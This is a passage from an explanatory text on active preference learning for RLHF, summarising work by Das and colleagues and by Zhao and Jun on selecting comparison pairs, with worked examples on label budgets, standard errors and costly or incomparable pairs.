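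### How many labels can adaptive selection save?

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt and the pair of responses with the largest z'F⁻¹z. This rule omits the factor p(1 − p) that appears in the D-criterion. They prove that the loss on the worst prompt falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and give an example in which choosing prompts at random fails.

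In that example, all but one of N prompts have the same feature difference between their two responses, and the last prompt has a different one. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random comparisons, there is at least a 98% chance that the last prompt is never chosen and the better response wins every time. The fitted model then picks the wrong response to the last prompt and loses about 9.2 in reward there. A rule that selects uncertain pairs would reach this prompt quickly. But the loss averaged over all 10,000 prompts is only about 0.0009, so the example matters mainly to a developer who needs the right response to every prompt.

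Their experiments compared their method with random selection. In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier judged 5,000 pairs of movie reviews completed by GPT-2. The reward model was more accurate with 5% of the labels, chosen by their method, than with 40% chosen at random. They then trained one policy on a reward model that used 10% of the labels, chosen by their method, and another on the best reward model from random selection, which used 40%. The first policy won 60% of comparisons against the second.

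The second experiment used dialogue prompts and a model with 2 billion parameters. With 2,000 labels for each method, the policy based on selected pairs again won 60% of the time. Another reward model provided the labels and judged the results. To make selection more important, the researchers raised the share of close pairs in the training pool to 56%, from about 43% in the source data. Neither experiment shows how much the method would save with human judges or with an ordinary mix of pairs, or whether it beats other selection rules.

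Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to choosing pairs by uncertainty alone. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 with a standard error of 1 for one pair, and 0.3 with a standard error of 0.4 for another. The first gap is less certain, but under a normal approximation its sign has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, compared with 23% for the second. If the aim is to predict which response people prefer, the next label should go to the second pair.

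Their design therefore divides the labels so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(z'F⁻¹z) / |z'θ|,

where θ is the true weight vector. Since θ is unknown, an adaptive method has to work with estimates. Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels their method needs is close to the minimum for the particular set of pairs, up to a factor that depends on how large the reward gaps can be. They also report better accuracy for the same number of labels than earlier methods on real and simulated data.

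Under this criterion, many labels can go to differences that hardly matter. If two responses can only be compared directly, reducing the standard error to half of their reward gap takes about 20 comparisons for a gap of 1 and 1,600 for a gap of 0.1. Choosing the wrong response in the second case lowers the reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should also correctly order the responses below the best one, and that a measure based only on the chosen response would miss errors in that order. Their argument is strongest when a developer uses the whole ranking, and weaker when the model only has to select one good response.

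### Labels that cost more or matter less

All these criteria assume that each comparison takes the same time and that judges answer according to the model. Close pairs often violate both assumptions, because they take longer to judge and judges may overlook part of a small difference. Pukdee and colleagues also found that better connectivity didn't help when the reward gaps were too small. Very unequal pairs can reveal little about either item, as in Shen and colleagues' example of a chess champion playing a beginner. Someone collecting comparisons can account for differences in time by dividing the expected gain from each pair by the time it takes to judge, as measured in a small trial with real judges.

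Some pairs can't sensibly be compared. Only someone who has seen two movies can compare them, and judges may have no meaningful preference between a poem and an answer to a tax question. Osting and colleagues suggest excluding such pairs from the greedy rule. In the path example, if nobody can compare options 1 and 4, the best remaining choice is to compare 1 with 3 or 2 with 4, which raises λ2 to 1, while comparing 1 with 4 would have raised it to 2. They also suggest asking for new movie ratings from users who have already rated many movies, since each new rating creates a comparison with every earlier one by the same user.

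A well-connected design can also waste labels on options that nobody will use. Suppose a developer has 900 comparisons and only needs to find the best of ten responses, whose scores are all fairly close. Spreading the comparisons evenly across all pairs gives the difference between any two scores a standard error of about 0.20. If the developer instead spreads 450 comparisons evenly and uses the other 450 to compare the two leading responses, the standard error of the difference between those two falls to about 0.09.

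The first 450 comparisons may exclude the best response. They estimate the difference between two responses with a standard error of 0.28, so a response that is better than another by 0.5 has about a 4% chance of ranking below it after the first round. Keeping three or four responses for the second round reduces this risk but leaves fewer comparisons for each pair.
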